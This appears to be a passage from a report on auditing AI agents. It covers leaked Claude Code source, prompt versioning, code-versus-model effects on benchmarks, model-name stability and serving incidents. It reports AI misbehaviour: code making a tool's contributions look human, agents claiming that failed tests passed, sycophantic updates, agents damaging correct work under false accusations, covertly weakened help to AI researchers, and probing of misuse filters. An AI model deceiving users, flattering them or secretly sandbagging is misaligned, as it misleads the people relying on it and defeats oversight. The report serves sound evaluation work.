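Findings of this kind also go out of date quickly. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July, and Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their April conclusions. They expect inventories, such as the number of tools, to be outdated within weeks and broad structure to last longer. An auditor needs to recheck a guarantee whenever the code it depends on changes, but that code may be a small part of the codebase.

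### The exposure of Claude Code's source

Claude Code was missing from Rombaut's sample because Anthropic distributes it only in compiled form, which is very hard to read. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of the tool's source code, and developers were studying them within hours, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

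The program appears to scan what people type for signs of frustration, including profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to record that the user was negative. It does this by pattern matching, without a language model. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told Scientific American that the result does not affect the model's replies and is used to measure whether users become more or less frustrated from one release to the next.

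Developers also found code that removes Anthropic's internal names, and even the phrase "Claude Code", when people use the tool in public software projects. This would make the tool's contributions look entirely human. Kim noted that users could force this feature on but not off, and thought it reasonable to hide internal code names but not to have an AI pretend to be human. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

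Nobody needed access to the model to discover any of this. The frustration check shows this clearly, since the same message will match the same patterns whichever version of Claude is answering. The program guarantees the removal of names only if it deletes them from the finished text itself, because the model may not follow a prompt that tells it to leave them out.

The code did not show what Anthropic does with the records it collects. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, told Scientific American that how a company uses such records is a separate governance question, and that records collected for one purpose can end up being used for others.

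Barbaste and colleagues studied the exposed source and found differences between what Anthropic's staff and its customers received. Numerical limits on reply length applied only in internal versions, as an experiment. A rule against claiming that failed tests had passed also applied only in internal versions, which received it first. An outsider testing the public product could not have discovered these differences. But the source dates from March, and the researchers note that the program Anthropic was distributing by July may differ.

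### What published prompts add

A prompt is good evidence of what the operator wanted, though it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. If the shop's prompt includes a policy of refunding goods that arrive damaged, and the agent refuses the claim for the cracked coffee machine, the ombudsman can judge the refusal against the shop's own policy. If the prompt instead included an instruction to discourage claims, the consumer group would have evidence against the shop even if the model ignored the instruction.

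The version history of a published prompt also shows when the operator changed its instructions. In April 2026, the prompt for Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, had a firm rule against saving changes to a project's history without being asked. By July, Mistral had removed the rule, recorded in its change log that it had "loosened" the constraint, and added instructions on how to save changes. OpenAI had dropped a similar rule from its newest prompts for Codex without replacing it. Barbaste and colleagues see these edits as part of a move from stating policy in prompts to enforcing it through program settings. Codex is weak evidence for this, because they also report that a setting related to the old rule was no longer in use by July.

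An auditor still has to work out which prompt the agent sends. OpenCode has nine basic prompts and selects one by the model's name. As an experiment, Mistral uses a remote service to give different users different versions of Vibe's prompt. Codex downloads its current instructions from OpenAI's server while it runs, and uses a copy in the program only as a fallback. Its repository also contains older prompt files that no code refers to, so an auditor who read them would be studying instructions that Codex no longer sends. Bekavac and Mayer took care with X to exclude code that the running system never reaches, and the same precaution is just as necessary for prompts.

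The shop can resolve this uncertainty by logging the full text of every request, but the log will not include anything the provider adds afterwards, such as OpenAI's system message for Codex.

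## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from its code

The $200 approval rule works the same way under any model, but the share of claims that the refund agent decides correctly depends on both the model and the orchestration code. Suppose the shop updates the code and switches to a newer model in the same week, and correct decisions rise from 60% to 72%. Its logs can't show which change caused the rise, because no claim went through the new code with the old model, or the old code with the new model. Finding out requires running those combinations on the same set of claims, which an auditor can do with the published code and an API key, as long as the provider still offers the old model.

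### A two-by-two test

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 60% | 66% |
| New code | 70% | 72% |

The new code alone adds 10 points and the new model alone adds 6. If these gains simply added up, the agent would reach 76% with both. It reaches only 72%, and the difference is called the interaction:

72 − 70 − 66 + 60 = −4 points.

This could be because the new code and the new model correct some of the same claims, which count only once when the two are combined. For example, the new code may calculate the number of days since delivery and add it to the model's input, while the new model may be able to calculate it from the dates unaided.

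Because the code and the model interact, there is no unique way to divide the 12-point gain between them. If the shop counts the code first, the code gets 10 points and the model gets the remaining 2. If it counts the model first, each gets 6. The code's share is therefore 83% or 50%, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. Averaging the two orders gives the code 8 points, which might be a fair way to divide credit but doesn't describe anything the agent does.

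The same method works for larger grids. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models under five programs on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split the average score y of model m under program h in run s into parts:

y = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,s)

Here μ is the average score over all runs, α is the difference between the model's average and μ, and β is the same difference for the code. The interaction γ is the difference between the average for a pair of model and code and μ + α + β, and ε is the difference between repeated runs of the same pair. Each term's share of the total variation is found by squaring it and adding up the squares over all runs. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58%, the code for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. On questions that required searching long patient histories,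 the code and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models under three programs on 642 programming tasks. The code accounted for 0.29% of the variation, the model for 2.65% and their interaction for 0.36%. Nearly all the rest came from differences in task difficulty (31.7%) and unexplained variation between single attempts (65.0%). Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before their analysis, which removes most of the variation from those two sources, so their percentages look very different. If we count only the variation that each study assigns to the model, the code or their interaction, the model's share is about 80% in the programming study and 71% in the medical one.

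These shares also depend on which models and programs the researchers choose. Adding one very weak model would raise the model's share without any change to the code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test on 15 online-retail tasks, the closest of these tests to the refund agent's work. The code accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%. The researchers treat these figures as rough estimates because repeating one of the 12 combinations of model and program changed its score by 13 points.

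### Similar scores at very different cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models under three open-source programs on 50 command-line tasks. The table gives their results with 95% intervals.

| Model | Program | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose | 48% (34–62) | 28,000 (21,000–40,000) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenHands | 50% (36–64) | 841,000 (610,000–1.21 million) |
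| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode | 50% (36–64) | 1.15 million (733,000–1.84 million) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose | 38% (24–52) | 37,000 (25,000–61,000) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenHands | 46% (32–60) | 843,000 (537,000–1.35 million) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode | 46% (32–60) | 1.55 million (1.01–2.50 million) |

With the same model, the programs' pass rates differ by 0 to 8 percentage points, but OpenCode uses about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The largest difference in pass rate is between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, and its interval runs from 18 points in OpenCode's favour to zero. With Qwen, the interval runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. Fifty tasks are too few to tell whether the code has no effect on pass rates or a fairly large one.

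The 40-fold figure should also be treated with some caution. Goose's total for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low for a program that loads a list of the project's files at the start. Vats and Golev used the token counts that each program reported, and they list differences in counting as one possible cause of the gap. Dan and colleagues found much smaller gaps. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task under one program and 1.3 million under another, and GLM-5.3 used about the same number under all three programs.

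Vats and Golev also argue that each program has its own way of failing, whichever model it runs. OpenHands submitted wrong solutions that looked plausible, which Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose and OpenCode differed less clearly from each other, because they had the same most common type of failure. OpenCode ran out of time more often, but it was the only program without a limit on turns.

Rerunning an unchanged agent alters some outcomes, so the effect of changing its program has to be compared with the effect of a rerun. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that, on a set of hard tasks, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median, a different program also changed 13%, and a different model changed 26%.

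### Two cases where scores rose sharply

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own program, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The second score then rose to 95%, but only because the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible.

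The same announcement includes results for an older model, Opus 4.1, which allow a two-by-two test with real numbers (before the regrading):

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 42% | 78% |

Starting from Opus 4.1 under CORE-Agent, switching only the program to Claude Code lowers the score by 9 points, and so does switching only to the newer model. Switching both raises it by 27. The interaction is therefore 45 points, larger than any other effect in the table. Claude Code scores 36 points higher than CORE-Agent with the newer model, but 9 points lower with Opus 4.1. The team wasn't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

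Faulty tasks may explain part of the rise. Several of the same researchers later repaired the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.5 scored 82% on the new version under CORE-Agent and 90% under Claude Code, with overlapping intervals. Those runs also used different reasoning settings. The next model, Opus 4.6, did better under CORE-Agent, solving all 39 tasks. But GPT-5.4 still scored 51% under CORE-Agent and 95% under Codex, so large differences remained after the repair. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and program are "not cleanly separable".

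The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official program and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's program kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. It also measured the limit in tokens rather than characters and used a different OpenAI API, which the company recommends to developers in the same post. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% when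 the program uses the provider's features for keeping reasoning and shortening history.

Crediting these gains to the orchestration code alone is misleading. The code turns the features on, but nobody outside the provider can read the preserved reasoning, as with Codex's encrypted blocks.

### Rules that matter for some models only

Ordinary pieces of an agent's code often interact strongly with the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, program and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra when both ran in OpenHands, but 30 points lower when both ran in Pi.

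Two rules help explain such differences. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept requesting a file edit without including the new text. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra was well suited to Pi because it set its own time limits on most commands.

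An auditor could find both rules by reading the code, but she could not tell from it that Kimi K3 makes that mistake, or how often. She therefore could not predict that the first rule would matter much more for Kimi than for other models.

Most models are less sensitive to the program running them than this. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models under seven programs on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores under the best and worst programs differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points.

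### Assigning each decision to the code or the model

Scores measure how much the code matters, but not which decisions it controls. Zhang and colleagues propose an ownership map, which lists the decisions that affect the result and records whether the code or the model makes each one.

The researchers developed their map of an agent's decisions on their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service. The map lists five decisions: whether to retry after an error, which duplicates to remove, which summary rows to drop, when to fetch another page and when to submit. In the original program, the code made all five, so the scores measured the code. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave all five decisions to the model and compared the submissions with the correct records, eight models'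 average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

The table is a map for the refund agent. It needs a third owner, because staff make one of the decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Could a new model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a claim deserves a refund | Model | Yes |
| How much to request | Model | Yes |
| Whether the request needs approval | Code | No |
| Whether to approve it | Staff | Only by changing what they read |
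| Whether to retry a failed look-up | Code if it retries automatically, otherwise the model | Only if the model decides |
| When to stop | Model, unless the code reaches a limit first | Yes, within the limit |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could draw such a map from source code. In each of three attempts, it classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly, and the one it kept getting wrong was ambiguous. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 15 decisions were the same five in each of three programs. The programs were the researchers' own reference versions, and they had already written down the answers. Nobody has shown that the method is as accurate on a product with a million lines of code, where finding the relevant decisions may be harder than classifying them.

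A map also doesn't show whether a decision matters. In an intermediate version of the benchmark, the model could retry or skip a page after an error. It never skipped one in 120 runs, so leaving this decision to the model produced no differences between models.

### Whether the model is interchangeable

Strands Agents, which publishes orchestration code, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 under its program, against 30.16% on the leaderboard. The comparison uses the same model throughout, so it can't confirm some developers' view that the orchestration code is the real product and the model is a part anyone can swap. That would require testing different models under the same program. Strands also has an obvious interest in promoting this view.

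Researchers who have varied the model and the code separately found that the model usually matters more. In both of the larger grids of model and code combinations, the model accounts for most of the explained variation, and swapping it changes twice as many outcomes as swapping the code. The claim that the code matters more is most plausible for tasks that nearly every model can do. Dan and colleagues found that 11 combinations of model and code solved between 87% and 99% of the 642 programming tasks, so a buyer with easy tasks could choose by price. On the 51 hardest tasks, the range was 53% to 98%.

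Models were interchangeable in the trade-records benchmark because the code made every important decision, so a script could replace the model altogether. Full interchangeability isn't possible for a shop that wants a model to judge whether a coffee machine arrived cracked, because the shop is leaving an important decision to the model.

The CORE-Bench team drew almost the opposite conclusion from its own result. It expects open-source developers to find it harder to swap models and still compete if companies tune their models to their own programs. The evidence that a model performs better with its own company's program is mixed. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best program for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete and found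 that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's own simpler programs.

### Refusals, honesty and bias

Task scores may reveal little about the behaviour that most concerns the consumer group. Two versions of the refund agent could both decide 72% of claims correctly, even if one paid too many dishonest customers and the other rejected too many honest ones. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a GLM model. On one set of cases, the model acted too early 66% of the time under one program and 29% under another. Its failures to act at all rose from 1% to 37%, so its total failure rate hardly changed.

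The code can also change how often a model refuses without making the agent more dangerous. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of directly worded harmful requests on its own, but only 8.7% inside a drug-research agent. The share of requests that produced harmful help was low in both cases, at 2.7% for the model alone and 1.3% for the agent. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore conclude that the agent was much less safe than the model alone.

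An agent's honesty under pressure also depends on the combination of model and code. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. Grok 4.5 did so in 27% of cases under Claude Code and 43% under OpenCode, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 48% and 50% under all four agent programs. A customer who wrongly insists that the agent misread the delivery date applies similar pressure.

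*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that models gave truthful answers to 83.5% of questions when asked directly, 84.4% under a simple agent loop, and 64.2% under a map-reduce program, which splits the work into parts and combines the results. The study also tested for bias, using questions to which the right answer is sometimes "unknown", and did not confirm its prediction that more elaborate programs would lead models to choose that answer more often. None of these tests involved refunds, so the consumer group would still have to run the shop's own code and model on claims that differ only in, say, the quality of the customer's English.

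## Whether a model name refers to a fixed system

If the consumer group runs those tests, it can identify the model in its report only by the name in the shop's settings. Someone who reads the report six months later and finds the same name in the settings will naturally assume that the results still apply. That assumption is safe only if the provider has served the same system under that name since the tests.

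*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that auditors have borrowed the assumption that a name refers to a fixed system from ordinary software, where engineers have worked to make it true. A security warning about a program lists the affected versions, and users can check which one they have. Providers of closed models rarely offer anything comparable.

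### What a name leads to

An identifier i, here a model name, leads to a serving configuration through a process that Ristea and Mavroudis call resolution, r. With a closed model, the provider's servers carry out the resolution. For each request, they determine which weights, hidden instructions, filters and machines will handle it. The result can depend on the circumstances of the request, c, such as the time, the region or the customer's account. The name has referential stability over a context C if

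r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

where s is the same configuration throughout. A context can be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination of these, so a name can be stable over a week and unstable over a year.

The table compares model names with identifiers that programmers use. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. A pinned version is a model name, usually dated, that the provider presents as fixed.

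| Identifier | What it leads to | What keeps it stable | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact file | Mathematics: a changed file gets a different hash | Yes, by calculating the hash again |
| Package name and version, such as 1.4.2 | One published release | The rules of the registry that distributes it | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Git branch | The newest state of a project's code | Nothing, since developers intend it to move | Yes, because each state has its own hash |
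| General model name, such as gpt-4o | The version the provider currently assigns to it | Nothing, since the provider intends it to move | Not directly |
| Pinned version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | A version the provider presents as fixed | The provider's promise | Not directly |

A software package can also change or disappear while programs still refer to it by name. In 2016, thousands of programs broke when a small package called left-pad was removed from the npm registry. Many projects now record the exact version and hash of every package they use, which they can do because they have the files. A shop that uses a closed model never receives the model's files, so it cannot hash them.

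Taken literally, the definition would make a name unstable if a request went to a different kind of chip, because hardware is part of the serving configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore count a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. They give no test of what is material, and the answer has to depend on what is being certified. A fault in how the model processes images matters to a certificate about damage claims with photos, but perhaps not to one about late deliveries.

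### A certificate for the refund agent

Suppose the assessor's March certificate covers the $200 approval rule and gives a refusal rate of 4% for honest claims. She can identify the shop's code by its hash, which a regulator can check in September, but she can identify the model only by its name.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim bound if the name it relies on leads to a single configuration throughout the context in which people will use the claim. The regulator wants to rely on the refusal rate in September, so the context runs from March to September. If the provider materially changed the serving configuration in June, the claim is unbound. It may still be true, since the new configuration might also refuse 4% of honest claims, but nobody can establish that from the certificate. (The name must also lead to something. A retired name is perfectly stable, because it always leads nowhere.)

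Suppose the regulator repeats the test and finds a refusal rate of 9%, on enough claims to rule out chance. The assessor may have made a mistake, the regulator may have chosen harder claims, or the model may have changed. The regulator can exclude the last explanation and look for the error only if the model name refers to a fixed system. Otherwise, she can't tell whether to blame the assessor or the provider.

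The assessor could protect herself by narrowing the context of her claim. "Between 3 and 5 March, through this account, the agent refused 4% of honest claims" is much more likely to be bound, because the provider had only three days to change anything, but it is also much less useful to the regulator.

Different companies can also serve a model under the same name. Microsoft's Azure cloud serves OpenAI's models, so the shop could use a model there that the assessor had tested on OpenAI's own API. Microsoft's filters and machines would then handle the requests, and she would need separate evidence that her results apply on Azure.

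In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Counting fingerprints

As a partial substitute for a hash, OpenAI's API could attach a label called a system fingerprint to each reply. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines the label as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the label perhaps a few times a year.

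Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, 11,600 for each, in batches of 100 requests. Because a developer's own settings can also alter the fingerprint, they kept the prompt, account, internet address and seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) the same throughout. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, to zero, so any remaining variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

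| Model name | Kind | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | General | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | General | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Pinned | 77 | 14.8% |

These figures limit how often two responses would have the same fingerprint. If fingerprint k has share p(k), two responses drawn at random match with probability Σ p(k)², which can't exceed the largest share. So even for the most stable model name, at least 81% of such pairs would have different fingerprints. A certificate that covered only the most common fingerprint would apply to less than a fifth of the responses.

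The main objection is that a new fingerprint shows only that the provider's equipment has a new label. OpenAI might run identical weights on a hundred groups of machines with slightly different software, each with its own label, and no customer would notice a difference. The published results are counts of labels and include no comparison of the replies' text, so they can't show that any of the differences were material. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this variation as noise that tests of a model's identity will have to tolerate.

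Given this objection, the new fingerprints don't show that OpenAI's pinned models kept changing their behaviour during those two months. But the fingerprint still isn't a useful tool for auditors. If harmless differences in equipment constantly produce new fingerprints, an auditor who sees another one can't tell whether it matters.

The names carried some information about the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, or 94% of all those seen for that version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to it. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with each other or with any other name. This is modest evidence that the pinned names pointed to separate models, as OpenAI says.

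Auditors of new agents are unlikely to have even this much. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, meaning it discourages further use, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that the company's newer Responses API doesn't include it. A refund agent has to call tools, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its running list of API changes, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol can do so only through the Responses API.

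### A model update: GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest documented case of a silent change to a model is an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was too eager to please, and late that night it changed the hidden system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

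OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it.

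This account concerns ChatGPT, which used what *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) calls a custom GPT-4o model. The change would probably not have affected a shop that used a pinned GPT-4o version through the API. The risk is greater with a general name whose underlying model changes with ChatGPT's, such as today's chat-latest. OpenAI's changelog lists six releases or updates of chat-latest between May and November 2026 and recommends other models for products.

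Suppose the refund agent had depended on a name of that kind in April 2025. An auditor with the shop's full code, prompts and logs would have found no edit to the code or the prompt, and the same model name beside every reply. The replies might have become warmer, and the agent might have refunded more customers who insisted they were right. If the shop handled enough claims, she could have seen the refund rate rise on Friday and fall the following week. But she couldn't have determined from the logs whether the model had changed or the shop had received different claims, and OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt would not have appeared in them.

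A routine retest might not have helped either, since OpenAI's own tests missed the problem. She would have needed cases designed to measure how easily the agent gives in.

### Faults in the serving stack: Claude in August and September 2025

A provider can also accidentally change the system behind a model name. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of erratic answers, and Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run its models.

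The longest-lasting fault was in routing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that from 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its machines, which made the fault much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

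The other two faults arose on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that Anthropic uses to run Claude. A wrong setting corrupted some replies from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip, interfered with the step that shortlists likely next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

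None of this was deliberate, and Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It also holds its three kinds of hardware to strict equivalence standards, so it intended each model name to mean the same thing everywhere, but for several weeks this was not the case. *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025), a commentary thread, presumes that the long-context servers held a differently trained model. If so, the name Sonnet 4 referred to two sets of weights at once.

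The routing fault was "sticky", which means that a session sent to the wrong servers tended to stay there. In the worst hour, it would therefore probably have affected around 16% of refund claims, with most or all of the calls in those claims going to the wrong servers. Some customers would have had a consistently worse agent than others who wrote in the same hour. If each call had been routed independently, a claim that took four calls to the model, as the coffee machine claim did, would have had a chance of 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%, of having at least one call sent to the wrong servers.

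The auditor's logs would show the same model name for misrouted calls as for normal ones. She might notice corrupted text, but a misrouted reply could look like a poor decision. At the August rate of one request in 125, she would have been unlikely to find a pattern. Pinning the model name would not have protected the shop, because the faults were in the infrastructure behind the name.

Her logs could still have been better evidence than some of what Anthropic had. According to the postmortem passages quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The shop keeps its own customers' conversations, so its auditor could at least have shown that something went wrong on 31 August, even without knowing what.

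Complaints about a product can have causes unrelated to the serving stack. The faults in Claude Code in March and April 2026 came from changes to the product around the model, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports.

### A deliberate intervention: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One passage described a safeguard that would make the model less helpful to people working on frontier language models, for example by building training systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

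For suspicious requests about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 handed over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. With frontier model development, it would continue to answer under its own name, and the user would see no notice. The card listed three possible methods:

- Prompt modification, in which the provider alters the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction.
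- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The card also gave reasons. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. Anthropic later added a national-security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips.

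Critics attacked both the restriction and its secrecy. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier (a program that detects certain requests), as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's reasons for the restriction but thought hiding it was a serious mistake.

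On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement that explains the choice. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

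The company kept the restriction but made it visible. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps now send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can instead choose an automatic switch to another model, and the response then records the switch. The revised card also confirms that the first version of the restriction modified Claude's capabilities while it was running.

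This case hardly concerns the refund agent, which doesn't build language models, but it could concern an AI laboratory whose coding agent used Fable 5 on 9 June. An auditor with all of that agent's code, prompts and logs would have seen complete requests, the name Fable 5, and replies with no sign of interference. If Anthropic had modified a prompt, the log would contain the version the laboratory sent, not the one the model received. Steering and fine-tuning don't change the prompt, so even a copy of the text the model received would not have revealed them. An expert might have found an answer disappointing, but could not have told whether it had been deliberately weakened or was an ordinary poor answer.

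She would have learned of the safeguard only from the system card, which could not show which replies the safeguard had affected. Since the change, the API's response has included that information, but the laboratory's orchestration code has to save the whole response because a log of the text alone might omit it.

Whether the name "Fable 5" was stable during those two days depends on how we count configurations. If each treatment of a request is its own configuration, the name led to different configurations depending on what the user asked. Even then, the safeguard would have made no difference in a context limited to refund claims, and a certificate for the refund agent would have stayed bound. If the safeguard is instead part of a single configuration, which Anthropic applied consistently from launch until it changed the policy, then the name was stable and the problem was concealment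 of the safeguard, which pinning a version would not have fixed.

### Reasons for changing a model without notice

Many changes to the system behind a model name are ordinary maintenance. Ristea and Mavroudis mention safety improvements, capacity management and gradual releases, in which a provider gives a new configuration to some users before others. If a provider had to announce every time it moved traffic between machines, it would publish so many notices that few people would read them.

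Security is a stronger reason for providers not to announce changes to a model. If a provider finds a way to trick its model into ignoring its filters, announcing the repair before it has reached every server would help attackers. Anthropic similarly argues that someone who knows exactly when a misuse filter acts can probe it by rewording a request until it gets through.

These are stronger reasons to withhold the details of a change, at least for a while, than to withhold the fact that something changed. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, researchers asked for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model that had none. They did not mind if its built-in instructions stayed secret, and only needed its behaviour to stay the same after they had published results. A provider could meet much of this need by giving the whole serving configuration a version number and increasing it at every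 material change, without explaining the change.

The provider would have to decide which changes were material enough for a new version number. The fingerprint measurement shows why a number that changed with every difference would be useless. But OpenAI judged its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might not have changed the number for that update.

### What pinned versions and change notices offer

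A pinned version protects the shop from planned replacements of the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the underlying model stays constant for as long as its ID exists. The promise also covers the IDs without dates that Anthropic introduced with its 4.6 generation, so an auditor can't recognise a pinned Claude version by looking for a date. It does not cover the aliases for some earlier models. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved those aliases to a new version within a week of its release, according to the company's *The next generation of Claude Models*. OpenAI also moves general names while keeping older versions available. When it pointed gpt-realtime-mini to a newer version in January 2026, its changelog gave the previous version's dated name for anyone who still needed it.

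The shop should therefore use a pinned version, and the auditor can confirm from the settings that it does. But she has to trust the provider about which system runs under that name, unless she tests the replies statistically or the provider offers attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware.

A provider's promise not to change a model's weights may cover less than an auditor needs, even if the provider keeps it, because the same weights can behave differently under different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but on a test of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task.

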